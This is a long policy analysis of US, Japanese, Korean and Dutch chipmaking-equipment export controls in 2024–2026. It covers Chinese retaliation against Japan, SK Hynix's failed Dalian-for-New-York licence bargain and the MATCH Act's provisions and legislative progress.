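In September 2024, while Washington and Tokyo were discussing tighter controls, Bloomberg reported that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it further limited the sale or servicing of chipmaking machines. Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that Beijing might cut off minerals that carmakers need.

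Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, but the danger was believable because China had held up rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands.

The threat gave Toyota, Japan's largest manufacturer, the same interest in opposing tighter rules that Tokyo Electron and Nikon had. Toyota had also invested in TSMC's Japanese factory, so it already had a part in the country's chip policy.

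Japan's fear of Chinese retaliation became part of its talks with Washington. Bloomberg reported that American officials were working with Japan on a plan to secure mineral supplies and expected to reach agreement by the end of the year. Later that month a Japanese official told the Financial Times that the talks were still fragile because China might retaliate.

In the worked example, a Chinese threat raises the ally's cost and therefore the payment it can ask for. For Japan, that payment would have been a US promise of help if it lost the minerals. Such a promise costs Washington little unless Beijing acts, but it is hard to keep because new mines and refineries take years to build.

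Japan got its exemption in December and adopted only a limited extension the next spring. This is consistent with Tokyo using its exposure to China to get better terms, but a government that was simply afraid would have given Washington the same warnings. The press reports don't show whether Tokyo would have accepted tighter controls if its mineral supply had been secure.

### Chinese pressure in 2026

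China has since put heavy pressure on Japan, but over Taiwan and defence rather than chip controls. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. China imposed export controls on Japanese organisations on 24 February 2026 and added another 40 on 29 June.

Twenty of the 40 can no longer receive any Chinese goods with both civilian and military uses, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026). They include the National Institute for Defense Studies, three military research centres and several Mitsubishi defence contractors. The ban also applies to anyone outside China who passes such goods on to them, so China now claims authority over foreign resales much as the United States does.

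The other 20, including Mitsui E&S and OKI Circuit Technology, are on a watch list. Their Chinese suppliers must submit a risk assessment and a written promise that the goods will not strengthen Japan's military. China's commerce ministry said it was acting to curb Japanese remilitarisation and nuclear ambitions.

On 8 September China targeted Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical that factories use to form thin films of silicon and other materials on wafers. Chinese importers must now pay customs a deposit of up to 99.2% on supplies from Japan, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). Japan protested the measure, which covers Shin-Etsu Chemical and other producers and is provisional while China completes an anti-dumping investigation.

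The deposits apply to Japanese sales, whereas the 2024 warnings were about Japan's supplies. The deposits also hurt Chinese chipmakers, because Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade and the highest deposit nearly doubles the cash needed to import it. Beijing was evidently willing to raise costs somewhat for its own chip industry.

China's pressure could make Japan more willing to tighten its chip controls. The threat of retaliation restrains a government only if it expects to avoid punishment by holding back, and China is already punishing Japan over Taiwan. Each new penalty also supports the argument in Tokyo that China is a danger.

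But Beijing could still do much worse, for example by cutting off minerals to carmakers, and Tokyo can't count on American help. Tokyo had expected stronger support against Chinese retaliation, but analysts cited in The Star's *China's pressure campaign tests Trump's commitment to Japan* (2026) said Washington had held back, which makes any American promise of insurance less convincing. On balance, the quarrel has probably made Japan less willing to announce new controls on its own initiative. The absence of new equipment controls in 2026 fits this view, though METI may also have been waiting to see what Congress would do.

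### The MATCH Act and Tokyo Electron

The Dutch government has openly opposed the MATCH Act, and five other EU countries backed the Dutch position at a ministerial meeting on 30 November, as Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported.

The Japanese government does not appear to have published a position on the bill. Hamamoto, whose company sells export control software, thinks the government will keep coordinating closely with Washington while describing its controls as Japan's own judgement. That is an outsider's opinion, but it matches what Nishimura did in 2023.

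Japan has reason to stay silent on the bill, because open opposition would irritate the United States, which guarantees its defence, and open support would invite more retaliation from China. Beijing has already attacked the bill as an abuse of national security, according to The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*. Beijing might punish Japan for complying even if American law left Tokyo little choice.

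METI could probably add machines to its list by the bill's deadline. The Senate version gives allies 150 days and the House committee's version 240, according to Hamamoto. The 2023 order took 114 days to go from draft to taking effect, and the extensions of 2024 and 2025 took effect about two months after publication. Meeting the deadline would be harder for servicing, because Japan would need new rules on repair work.

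Tokyo Electron has the most to lose among Japanese toolmakers. In the year to March 2025, roughly two-fifths of its ¥2.4 trillion in sales, or about ¥1 trillion, came from China. Sales to China by Japan's three main makers of wafer-stage tools then fell by nearly a fifth. If Tokyo Electron's fell at the same rate, they were about ¥800 billion in the year to March 2026. The bill would put only part of that at risk, because it targets advanced factories and machines that China cannot yet make in volume.

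The AI boom has made such a loss easier to bear. Tokyo Electron expects operating profit to rise by 87% this year to ¥1.17 trillion ($7.41 billion), an increase of about ¥540 billion, according to Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026). If it lost all ¥800 billion of its Chinese sales and half of that came out of profit, it would earn ¥400 billion less than expected but still more than last year. That calculation would change if AI spending slumped.

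Tokyo Electron may lose some of these sales even without a ban. Wang (2026), in *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers*, links the recent decline to China's effort to build its own equipment industry. As Chinese factories switch to domestic machines, Japan would lose less revenue from a ban, which would also keep less equipment out of China.

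## What did South Korea obtain for its factories in China?

South Korea obtained permission for Samsung and SK Hynix to keep bringing American machines into their Chinese memory factories. The permission first ran for one year, then had no end date, and since the start of 2026 has come a year at a time with limits on quantity. The Dutch and Japanese governments were protecting firms that sell machines to China, whereas the Korean firms need a steady supply of machines for factories they already own there.

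Washington can pressure Seoul more easily than The Hague because American toolmakers need American licences to supply the Korean factories in China. If talks with Seoul fail, Washington can block those shipments simply by leaving licence applications unanswered. ASML, by contrast, can keep shipping after failed talks with The Hague unless Washington takes further action.

Samsung and SK Hynix also make most of the world's HBM, but Seoul would find it hard to use this as bargaining power. If the two companies withheld HBM from Nvidia, they would lose the sales driving their current boom, and Micron would gain some of them. If they sold it to China in defiance of American rules, they would risk losing the supply of American machines to their factories in South Korea as well as in China.

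### From a one-year waiver to annual licences

The factories make two kinds of memory. Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Dalian make NAND flash, which keeps its data when the power is off and is used in storage drives. SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi makes DRAM.

| Period | What suppliers could ship | What stayed barred | What the Korean side gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Certain controlled equipment, for one year | Other controlled items without a licence | Nothing on the public record |
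| October 2023 to August 2025 | Nearly everything needed for NAND at Xi'an and DRAM at Wuxi | EUV machines and their special parts, software and technology | Civil use only, US approval of customers, technology plans, regular reporting |
| August to December 2025 | The same, while the status ran out | The same | Applications for the licences to come |
| From 2026 | Certain equipment in limited quantities | Equipment to expand or upgrade a factory | A new application each year |

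The controls of October 2022 threatened to cut the factories off from American machines almost at once. Within days, BIS gave Samsung and SK Hynix a waiver for what Export Compliance Daily (2025) describes as certain controlled equipment. The following month, Washington and Seoul announced a working group on export controls. But the waiver lasted only a year, and chipmakers order machines long before they use them, so the companies still had no assurance that they could finish what they were planning.

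Validated End User (VEU) status solved that problem by letting a named factory receive approved goods without a separate licence for each supplier. SK Hynix's Wuxi plant had held this status since 2010 and Samsung's Xi'an plant since 2013, but for a narrower range of goods. BIS's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) extended the range to everything under US export rules, except EUV equipment, that the plants needed to develop or produce their kind of memory. It also exempted the plants from the restriction on Americans supporting advanced Chinese factories, so American engineers could keep servicing the machines.

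The companies accepted supervision in exchange for VEU status. According to BIS's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023), a VEU factory must use what it receives only for civil purposes, get US approval of its customers, and follow technology protection rules and roadmaps. BIS also credited "close consultations" with the South Korean government. This is the best evidence that Seoul itself bargained for the factories, though BIS mentions no Korean promise about exports to China in the release.

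### The end of the open-ended exemption

On 29 August 2025 the Trump administration announced it would end the arrangement, which it called a "Biden-era loophole". In BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said such loopholes put American companies at a competitive disadvantage. BIS said it would license what the factories needed to keep operating, but did not intend to license equipment that would expand their capacity or upgrade their technology.

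The fairness argument is rather weak for memory chips. No American-owned factory in China had the same privilege, but Intel had just completed the sale of its Dalian plant to SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *US makes it harder for SK Hynix Samsung to make chips*. BIS's security argument was stronger, because an exemption with no end date let the factories keep installing newer machines in a country whose chip industry Washington was trying to hold back.

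BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian from the validated end-user list, effective 31 December. Dalian was still listed under Intel's name. BIS expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 495 hours, or about half an hour per form. The estimate leaves out the wait for an unpredictable decision, which is what matters to a factory. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, accused Washington of acting selfishly and turning export controls into a tool.

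South Korea had promised a month earlier to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs, but the promise did not preserve the factories' status. A Taiwanese-owned plant in China lost the same status, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*, so Washington was not singling out the Koreans.

BIS issued a licence for 2026 in December 2025, just before the old status expired. The companies could keep VEU status until Washington revoked it, but an annual licence lapses unless Washington renews it. Any delay in renewal now hurts the companies, and each renewal gives American officials another chance to ask for something in return.

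### HBM and the missing Korean exemption

Seoul had already suffered a different setback in December 2024, when BIS extended its controls to HBM. The rule covers memory stacks that carry more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, a generation then in wide use, carries about 819 gigabytes a second on roughly 120 square millimetres. That is nearly 7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, more than three times the limit. Older stacks in production also exceeded the limit, so the rule covered practically all HBM, with only a narrow exception for slower stacks.

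HBM already packaged with a processor counts as part of that processor, so Korean memory could still reach China inside an American chip such as the H20 whenever BIS allowed the chip. Chinese designers could no longer buy separate HBM stacks for their own processors, though they had stockpiled large quantities before the rule took effect.

In BIS's announcement, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the package as work done "in concert with our allies and partners". Yet BIS exempted exports of chipmaking machines from Japan and the Netherlands but not from South Korea. All three countries belonged to the multilateral export control regimes, so membership can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that South Korea, unlike the other two, had not adopted controls on chipmaking machines comparable to those of the United States.

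An exemption would have helped Korean toolmakers that sell to China, but it applied only to machines, so it would not have freed Samsung and SK Hynix to sell HBM there. Washington claimed direct authority over the two companies' HBM and did not need a Korean law or licensing officer, so Seoul could not offer its consent in exchange for concessions.

Seoul responded mildly. Its trade ministry said the damage would be limited and that it would keep talking to Washington. The ministry had some reason to be calm, because SK Hynix was selling most of its HBM to Nvidia and demand outside China was growing fast, but Samsung had more Chinese business to lose. Seoul may have kept quiet partly to protect the companies' VEU status, but that protection lasted less than nine months.

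### An American factory for a Chinese one

The 2026 negotiation over Dalian is the best-documented exchange in South Korea's case. SK Hynix offered Washington memory plants in New York in return for permission to install more American machines in China. The benefit was to go from the supplier to Washington, the opposite of the direction in the worked example.

SK Hynix agreed in 2020 to buy Intel's Dalian factory for $9 billion and took it over shortly before the October 2022 export controls, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Its Californian subsidiary, Solidigm, sells storage drives that use Dalian's output. Dalian is the only plant that makes Solidigm's current 192-layer flash, which goes into drives for AI and other data centres, according to TechSpot's *SK hynix reportedly offers to build a NAND fab in the US* (2026).

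A building at Dalian called Mod B was finished in 2023, when memory prices were low, and SK Hynix left much of it empty. *World's most valuable memory chip maker to US* (2026) quotes a TechInsights analyst who said prices rose sevenfold between mid-2023 and the autumn of 2026. By then Solidigm was selling every drive it could make, and it argued that filling Mod B would earn money for an American factory and supply customers until that factory opened.

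Solidigm's co-chief executive, Richard Chin, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler in late August 2026. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the officials seemed excited about an American plant and eager to work things out. Solidigm and Commerce officials met nearly ten times over about the next ten weeks, and the company refined several drafts of its licence applications with the department.

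Reuters reported on 14 October that SK Hynix had made the American plant conditional on the Dalian licences (Kwon, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 美 공장 건설 조건으로 中 장비 반입 허가 요구*). Two weeks later, *SK Hynix's Solidigm ties US$45B US NAND fab to Washington nod* (Chen, 2026) put the possible investment at $45 billion. The plan was for two plants in Marcy, in upstate New York, and the total might eventually have reached $100 billion.

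By early November the plan depended on several decisions in Washington:

- Commerce had to license the additional American machines for Mod B.
- Commerce also had to issue a separate licence for 2027, covering equipment to maintain the existing factory.
- The Treasury had to waive restrictions on outbound investment before SK Hynix could buy tools for China. Its officials said they would wait to see what Commerce did.

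Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, told Reuters that nothing would go ahead "without a green light from the White House". A federal investment tax credit due to expire at the end of the year also set a deadline. If this was the credit for chip factories, which covers 35% of qualifying costs, it could have been worth up to $15.75 billion on a $45 billion project.

### What counts as expansion?

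In a meeting in late October, Kessler repeated that the United States did not want more American tools going to China to expand or upgrade factories. Commerce did not formally reject the application. SK Hynix told Reuters that it was not seeking to expand Mod B's capacity, as the building had been complete since 2023. It said it was installing equipment there in consultation with the US government and with its authorisation.

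SK hynix thought it should get the licences because it would be equipping an existing cleanroom, the dust-free hall where chips are made, rather than building a new one, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026). TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) likewise describes the dispute as being over what "expansion" means.

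SK Hynix's definition is hard to accept if the American rule is meant to limit what factories in China can produce, because the case for filling the empty Mod B was that Dalian would then make and sell more chips. People familiar with the talks also told Reuters that the company needed to develop more sophisticated flash in China. If they were right, SK Hynix was asking for both more capacity and more advanced technology, which BIS had ruled out in August 2025.

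BIS could still have treated the two requests separately. It could have licensed more machines for the current 192-layer flash only, which would have raised output without bringing in a newer process. But an exception for SK Hynix would have encouraged Samsung to ask for the same at Xi'an and shown every other company that BIS's stated limit was negotiable.

### How the plan ended

Solidigm told New York officials on 3 December 2026 that it was withdrawing, and it ended its option to lease the land in Marcy, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026). The licences for additional equipment had still not been granted the next day. A spokesperson for New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment. Solidigm said it was considering sites around the world and had not made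 a decision.

The missing licences were probably not the only cause of the withdrawal. A slowdown in the flash market also contributed, according to one of Reuters' sources in The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). Prices for every type of NAND fell in November, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027 after Chinese cloud companies cut their orders. More output from Dalian and a new plant in New York were therefore both worth less in December than when the talks began.

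Funding was also a difficulty. SK Hynix had considered listing Solidigm on an American stock exchange to help pay for construction, but dropped the review on 23 October, citing market conditions. Nam adds that although SK Hynix has record earnings, it also has large investments to fund in South Korea. The company might therefore have postponed the New York plants even with the licences.

There is also some doubt about how firm the offer was. SK Hynix never publicly announced the condition, and said in a filing of 29 October only that it was reviewing ways to expand Solidigm's capacity. The account of the condition comes from unnamed people, who may have talked to the press to put pressure on Commerce. Anthony Picente, the county executive for the area, supported part of their account on the record, saying that Solidigm still needed licences and had been unable to get everything in place.

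Commerce let the deadline approach without giving way, even though the administration very much wants chip factories in the United States and its officials were initially keen on this one. They withheld a concession in China that looked modest and might have secured the factory. Part of the reason may be the scrutiny that followed reports about Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a woman whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. That scrutiny would have made it awkward to approve more American machines for China, whatever their purpose.

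### The company's bargain and the country's

The South Korean government openly took part in the talks that produced the 2023 exemption, but in press accounts of the Dalian talks, the negotiators are company executives and American officials. Solidigm described itself to Reuters as a "US-founded and headquartered company", as a firm might if it wanted to be treated as a domestic investor.

The only reported intervention by South Korean authorities worked against the plan. They raised concerns that listing Solidigm in the United States could harm SK Hynix's shareholders, and the company shelved the listing soon afterwards. The company cited market conditions, so the officials' concerns may not have been the reason. But the officials evidently did not treat the New York plants as a national bargaining chip to be protected above all else.

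SK Hynix could offer factories and jobs, but only the South Korean government could offer controls on exports of chipmaking machines or a law requiring memory makers to report their HBM shipments. If the exchange had succeeded, the United States would have gained domestic chip production in return for slightly loosening its restrictions on China, but it would have gained nothing for chip controls or a chip registry.

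The South Korean government negotiated over tariffs. Its 2025 deal, which included a $350 billion promise, covered cars, ships and much else, and the terms on chips concerned US duties on Korean chips. Reuters' accounts of the Dalian talks mention export licences, the Treasury waiver and the tax credit, but no tariff. Reuters also reported that the administration had been pressing SK Hynix to build more in America. The company is building an HBM packaging plant in Indiana and is reportedly in talks to lease part of Intel's planned factory in Ohio, but neither project is known to depend on the Dalian talks.

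Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington's aims of attracting chip factories and keeping technology from China place heavy burdens on the companies whose help it needs. Beijing makes a similar point for its own purposes, and the state-run Global Times urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure after the Dalian dispute became public.

Lee is right that the two aims conflict at Dalian, but that doesn't mean Washington should have approved the machines. If a large enough investment could win an exception, other foreign chipmakers would have a reason to keep their Chinese expansion plans to bargain with. But Washington's refusal also gives Seoul less reason to volunteer new controls of its own, because Seoul now knows that neither a national investment pledge nor a company's offer of $45 billion secured lasting terms. The MATCH Act's exemption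 for foreign-owned factories would not restore the companies' open-ended status either.

### How much does NAND matter for AI?

Washington's rules treat the Korean factories alike, but their products differ greatly in how much they matter to AI. To generate each word or part of a word, a language model reads through its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Suppose the weights take up 70 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second from its HBM, so it can read the weights in about 0.02 seconds. A fast data-centre drive made with NAND reads about 14 gigabytes a second, so it would take 5 seconds, some 240 times as long.

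Ordinary flash is therefore not a practical substitute for HBM. Data centres use flash to store training data, copies of a model saved during training, and records that may be needed again for users' requests. AI companies need a lot of this storage, so a shortage would raise their costs, but it would not stop them from training a leading model, whereas a lack of HBM could.

China is also much less short of NAND than of HBM. According to Counterpoint, China's YMTC had become the world's third-largest NAND supplier by the second quarter of 2026, so more NAND from a Korean-owned plant would add to the supply of a product that Chinese buyers can already get at home. SK Hynix and the American company SanDisk have been working on NAND that is stacked like HBM to make it much faster. If they succeed, the difference between NAND and HBM would shrink.

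The stronger security argument against equipping Mod B is that making tall stacks of flash cells takes advanced etching and deposition tools, which Chinese chipmakers want and could use for other products. Engineers trained at Dalian could move to YMTC, or SK Hynix could one day sell the plant to a Chinese buyer, as Intel sold it to SK Hynix. These risks are real, but slower and less certain than the effect of selling HBM to a Chinese chip designer.

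Wuxi is more sensitive than Dalian or Xi'an because it makes DRAM. SK Hynix makes its HBM in South Korea, so Wuxi doesn't directly supply Chinese AI chips, but its machines and skills are closer than those at the other two plants to what CXMT needs to mass-produce HBM. For nearly all the time it was in force, the 2023 exemption let Wuxi receive unlimited quantities of any equipment short of EUV. For AI, that was probably a larger concession than the one SK Hynix failed to get for Dalian.

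## Can Washington compel its allies instead of paying them?

To block exports by ASML or Tokyo Electron without their governments' consent, Washington has to apply American law to machines shipped from the Netherlands or Japan. BIS gave itself that power in December 2024 but exempted both countries. The MATCH Act would force Washington to end those exemptions by a fixed date unless the allies adopt matching controls first.

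### The December 2024 exemption

In December 2024 BIS claimed jurisdiction over almost any modern machine bound for certain Chinese chipmakers, but waived the licence requirement for exports from 33 countries. The exempt countries included the Netherlands, Japan and Germany, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. American toolmakers have factories in Singapore and Malaysia, so the rule also kept them from supplying those chipmakers from those factories.

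The exemption left licensing to the exempt governments, which spared Washington a public quarrel over sovereignty. But to qualify, a government needed only the power to refuse a sale and did not have to use it. Dutch and Japanese firms could therefore keep servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories. BIS kept its claim of jurisdiction, so it can end a country's exemption by removing that country from a list.

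### How the MATCH Act would work

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a Senate bill of the same name (2026) on 13 April. Both bills set out the same sequence of steps.

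Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State departments would list the machines to control. A machine would qualify if no "country of concern" (chiefly China) makes a comparable one in volume. Under the Senate bill, a Chinese machine counts as comparable if chipmakers outside China would be willing to choose it over the market leader's, and as made in volume if Chinese output meets 75% of demand from the countries of concern. If those countries needed 100 etching machines of some type and Chinese firms could supply only 70, the type would qualify for control however good the Chinese version was.

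Some machines go on the list automatically. They include everything that already needs a licence for China and all immersion DUV lithography machines, which the House bill covers however precisely they overlay one pattern on another. They also include cryogenic etching machines, which cut at very low temperatures, and the tools that make the vertical connections in stacked memory such as HBM.

The ban on listed machines would apply to all of China, so officials would no longer have to guess, as the Dutch do now, what a buyer will make with an immersion machine. But a Chinese factory making ordinary car chips could not buy one either.

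A separate ban would cover almost any useful item going to "covered facilities", which include advanced Chinese chip factories, plants belonging to SMIC, YMTC and CXMT, and Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. Including the equipment makers is meant to stop them from using American and allied parts to build replacements for the machines China can't buy.

Starting on the day of enactment, American officials must ask each supplier state to adopt the same controls, or policies "having the same practical effect". After 90 days they brief Congress on progress and on incentives that might help, but neither bill funds any incentives.

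On day 150 officials must tell Congress whether the allies have complied. They can postpone this once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and the defence and energy secretaries agree. They must also report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the deadline would be 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full postponement.

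Under the bills, if an ally has not complied, Commerce must extend US controls to its machines. The bills set the de minimis threshold at zero, so any controlled American content is enough to bring a foreign machine under the controls. ASML might avoid that test for an older immersion machine by replacing its Cymer laser with one from Japan's Gigaphoton and removing other controlled American parts. But the bills also cover any machine containing a chip designed or made with American technology, and they presume that chips meet this description, so hardly any modern machine could avoid the controls.

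Commerce could instead restrict what buyers do with American parts, for example by forbidding the use of Cymer's lasers in machines for China. The lasers ship from San Diego, so the Dutch government could not license them.

Servicing in covered facilities would need an American licence, which officials would refuse as a matter of policy. Servicing is defined broadly and includes repair, remote software updates, training, troubleshooting and maintenance advice.

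The countrywide ban exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China for as long as they stay foreign-owned. A summary from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026) describes this as an exception for American- or allied-controlled plants. The exemption covers the Samsung and SK Hynix factories, but BIS would keep its own limits on the American machines they receive.

Once an ally complies, officials may lift the American controls on its exports, but they are not required to. If the ally later weakens its rules, officials must reimpose the controls within 60 days.

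The House bill would expire after five years, while the Senate bill has no end date. ChinaTalk writes that the Act would make the machine controls permanent, which fits the Senate text better than the House one.

### The House retreats, the Senate does not

Toolmakers in the United States and abroad objected to the first House bill. One expert called it a "runaway train", according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026). American firms wanted their foreign rivals to face the same rules they did, but the bill also added countrywide restrictions that would have cut American firms' own exports.

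Baumgartner responded with a milder text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It dropped the automatic listing of cryogenic etching machines, which Lam Research and Tokyo Electron both make, but kept the ban on selling immersion machines anywhere in China. It also gave the allies three more months.

| | First House bill | House substitute | Senate bill | Defence bill, as reported |
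|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for diplomacy | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days | 150 days |
| Longest waiver | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days | Unpublished |
| Licences for listed machines | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Policy of denial | Unpublished |
| Servicing in covered facilities | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no set policy | Licence, with a policy of denial | US permission needed, but no outright ban |
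| Expiry | Five years | Five years | None | Unpublished |

The House and Senate bills have always differed somewhat in substance, although ChinaTalk calls them identical, and the House substitute differs more. Both House texts require officials to certify that *every* allied supplier has complied. Read literally, if the Netherlands held out, the servicing rule would also apply to Tokyo Electron's machines until officials chose to release Japan. Under the Senate bill, officials would judge each country separately, so Japan would have less reason to press the Dutch to comply.

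The substitute makes it easier for a machine to leave the list. Under the two original bills, officials compare Chinese machines with the market leader's as they stand on the day of enactment. The substitute sets no date for the comparison, so a type of machine that officials added to the list could drop off once Chinese firms caught up. Immersion machines would stay on the list regardless.

The substitute would also let officials reimpose controls if an ally's licensing becomes too lenient, even if its written rules stay the same. This could matter a great deal for the Netherlands, which publishes its rules but won't reveal how many servicing licences it grants.

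Two further provisions protect American companies. Officials may not use the waiver in a way that harms these companies' technological lead over allied rivals, and the substitute does not require Washington to adopt controls that the allies do not match in practice. The substitute also lists removing the allies' existing exemptions, which BIS granted in December 2024, as one way to enforce the Act. Washington could therefore carry out much of its threat by revoking them.

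### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The MATCH Act had not become law by 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The committee also adopted another amendment from Baumgartner that day, so the approved bill may differ from the substitute. In June he filed similar language with the House Rules Committee (2026), which decides which amendments reach the House floor.

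The annual defence bill then became the main route. The Senate's version stalled in July when Democrats, for unrelated reasons, voted against opening debate on it, according to a report that Senator Banks republished. Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another. American Compass, a conservative think tank, promoted a letter asking House leaders to keep the chip provisions in the final version.

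Tim Scott first publicly supported the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support mattered because he chairs the Senate Banking Committee, to which the Senate had referred the MATCH Act. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills in the defense bill, and that negotiators had softened the servicing ban into a requirement for US permission.

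The defence bill apparently combines the Senate's 150 days with the House's approach to servicing, though only the final text can confirm that. Both chambers must then pass it, and either the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

The administration's view is less clear. It had taken no public position on the bills by July. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But he was talking about AI chips and remote access, not chipmaking machines. Once the MATCH Act is in the defence bill, the president could stop it only by vetoing the whole bill.

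### The case for compulsion

Supporters of compulsion argue that Washington has already tried persuasion. It has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan since the Biden administration, generally adopting strict controls itself and giving them time to follow. Dutch and Japanese firms were still servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories more than three years after the January 2023 understanding. Supporters expect that more diplomacy would mainly give China more time to buy machines.

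The bill's supporters also say the present rules are unfair, because American toolmakers stopped servicing equipment in those factories while ASML and Tokyo Electron kept earning income from it. Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and the other sponsors say the bill would level the playing field (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*). According to ChinaTalk, servicing in China provides up to 25% of an allied company's income. That looks far too high for ASML, whose service revenue there is usually put at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, or about 3% to 4% of its 2025 sales. The complaint about unequal treatment is still fair, even if the sums are smaller than supporters suggest.

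In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast makes the largest claim for the bill, predicting that China can't make its own chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years. That overstates what a ban on new sales could do, because Chinese factories already own hundreds of the machines.

FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that favours tough policies on China, puts more weight on servicing, arguing that a halt could make Huawei's existing lithography machines obsolete within a few years.

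A statute would also make Washington's threat harder to dismiss. In the worked example of bargaining, the ally gets less as it becomes more certain that Washington will act. A president can quietly drop a threat made in private talks, and an ally may expect the current president to do so. But the MATCH Act would require officials to report to Congress by a set date.

The same commitment could also help the administration negotiate with Beijing. ChinaTalk describes a good-cop, bad-cop routine in which the administration tells Chinese negotiators that Congress has tied its hands. Bessent has said that being able to refer things to Congress is "very useful" in talks with China, although he was discussing another law.

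### The case against it

The Dutch government's main objection is that export licensing belongs to the exporting country. The MATCH Act lets allies write their own rules, but it sets what those rules must contain and when they must take effect. A Dutch minister could still sign each licence refusal but would have very little choice about the outcome.

Opponents also expect Chinese firms to replace what they lose. ChinaTalk found that ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly use local engineers in China, some of them subcontractors. If the companies left, Chinese factories could hire those engineers. Spare parts would be harder to replace, but unauthorised suppliers are common in the industry, and a Chinese company such as Beijing RSLaser might supply light sources. Chinese etching and deposition machines are already good enough, or nearly good enough, to make advanced chips.

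Lithography is different because losing ASML's machines might, in ChinaTalk's view, halt China's advanced chipmaking for some years. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) counts more than 300 ASML systems in China and estimates that output would suffer after 12 to 18 months without maintenance. Some of ChinaTalk's experts expect machines to stop within a year, though ChinaTalk doubts that whole factories would stop. Nobody has tested these estimates on a large fleet of modern machines, and the outcome would depend on how many spare parts the factories have stored.

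A ban on new sales looks weaker because CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. Both sides therefore see the servicing restriction as the strongest part of the bill, but negotiators softened it. Under the reported compromise, its effect would depend on how many licences BIS grants. Washington could approve routine repairs but refuse upgrades, or offer the Dutch more licences in return for something else. Control over servicing would then give Washington leverage, much as annual licences did with the Korean factories.

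Compulsion also gives foreign firms a reason to design American parts out of their products, as satellite makers did. ASML and Tokyo Electron could not soon escape US jurisdiction this way, because so many chips depend on American technology. But they could move orders away from American suppliers that Washington might use against them. Moving orders away from Cymer would be awkward for ASML, which owns it.

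European critics also call the policy inconsistent because Nvidia still sells some AI chips to China. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal. The other bills in the defence package would restrict American sales too, which would partly address this criticism.

China objects to the restrictions and to the pressure on third countries. Its embassy in Washington told Reuters that the United States was coercing others into a "technological blockade". In July Beijing denounced the plan to put the bills in the defence package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

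### The Dutch refusal

IO+ reports that by 18 November the Dutch foreign ministry had called the bill's claim over Dutch exports "unacceptable" and Prime Minister Rob Jetten had raised it in Washington. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". Quell (2026) writes in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that the cabinet was nonetheless preparing for the bill to pass.

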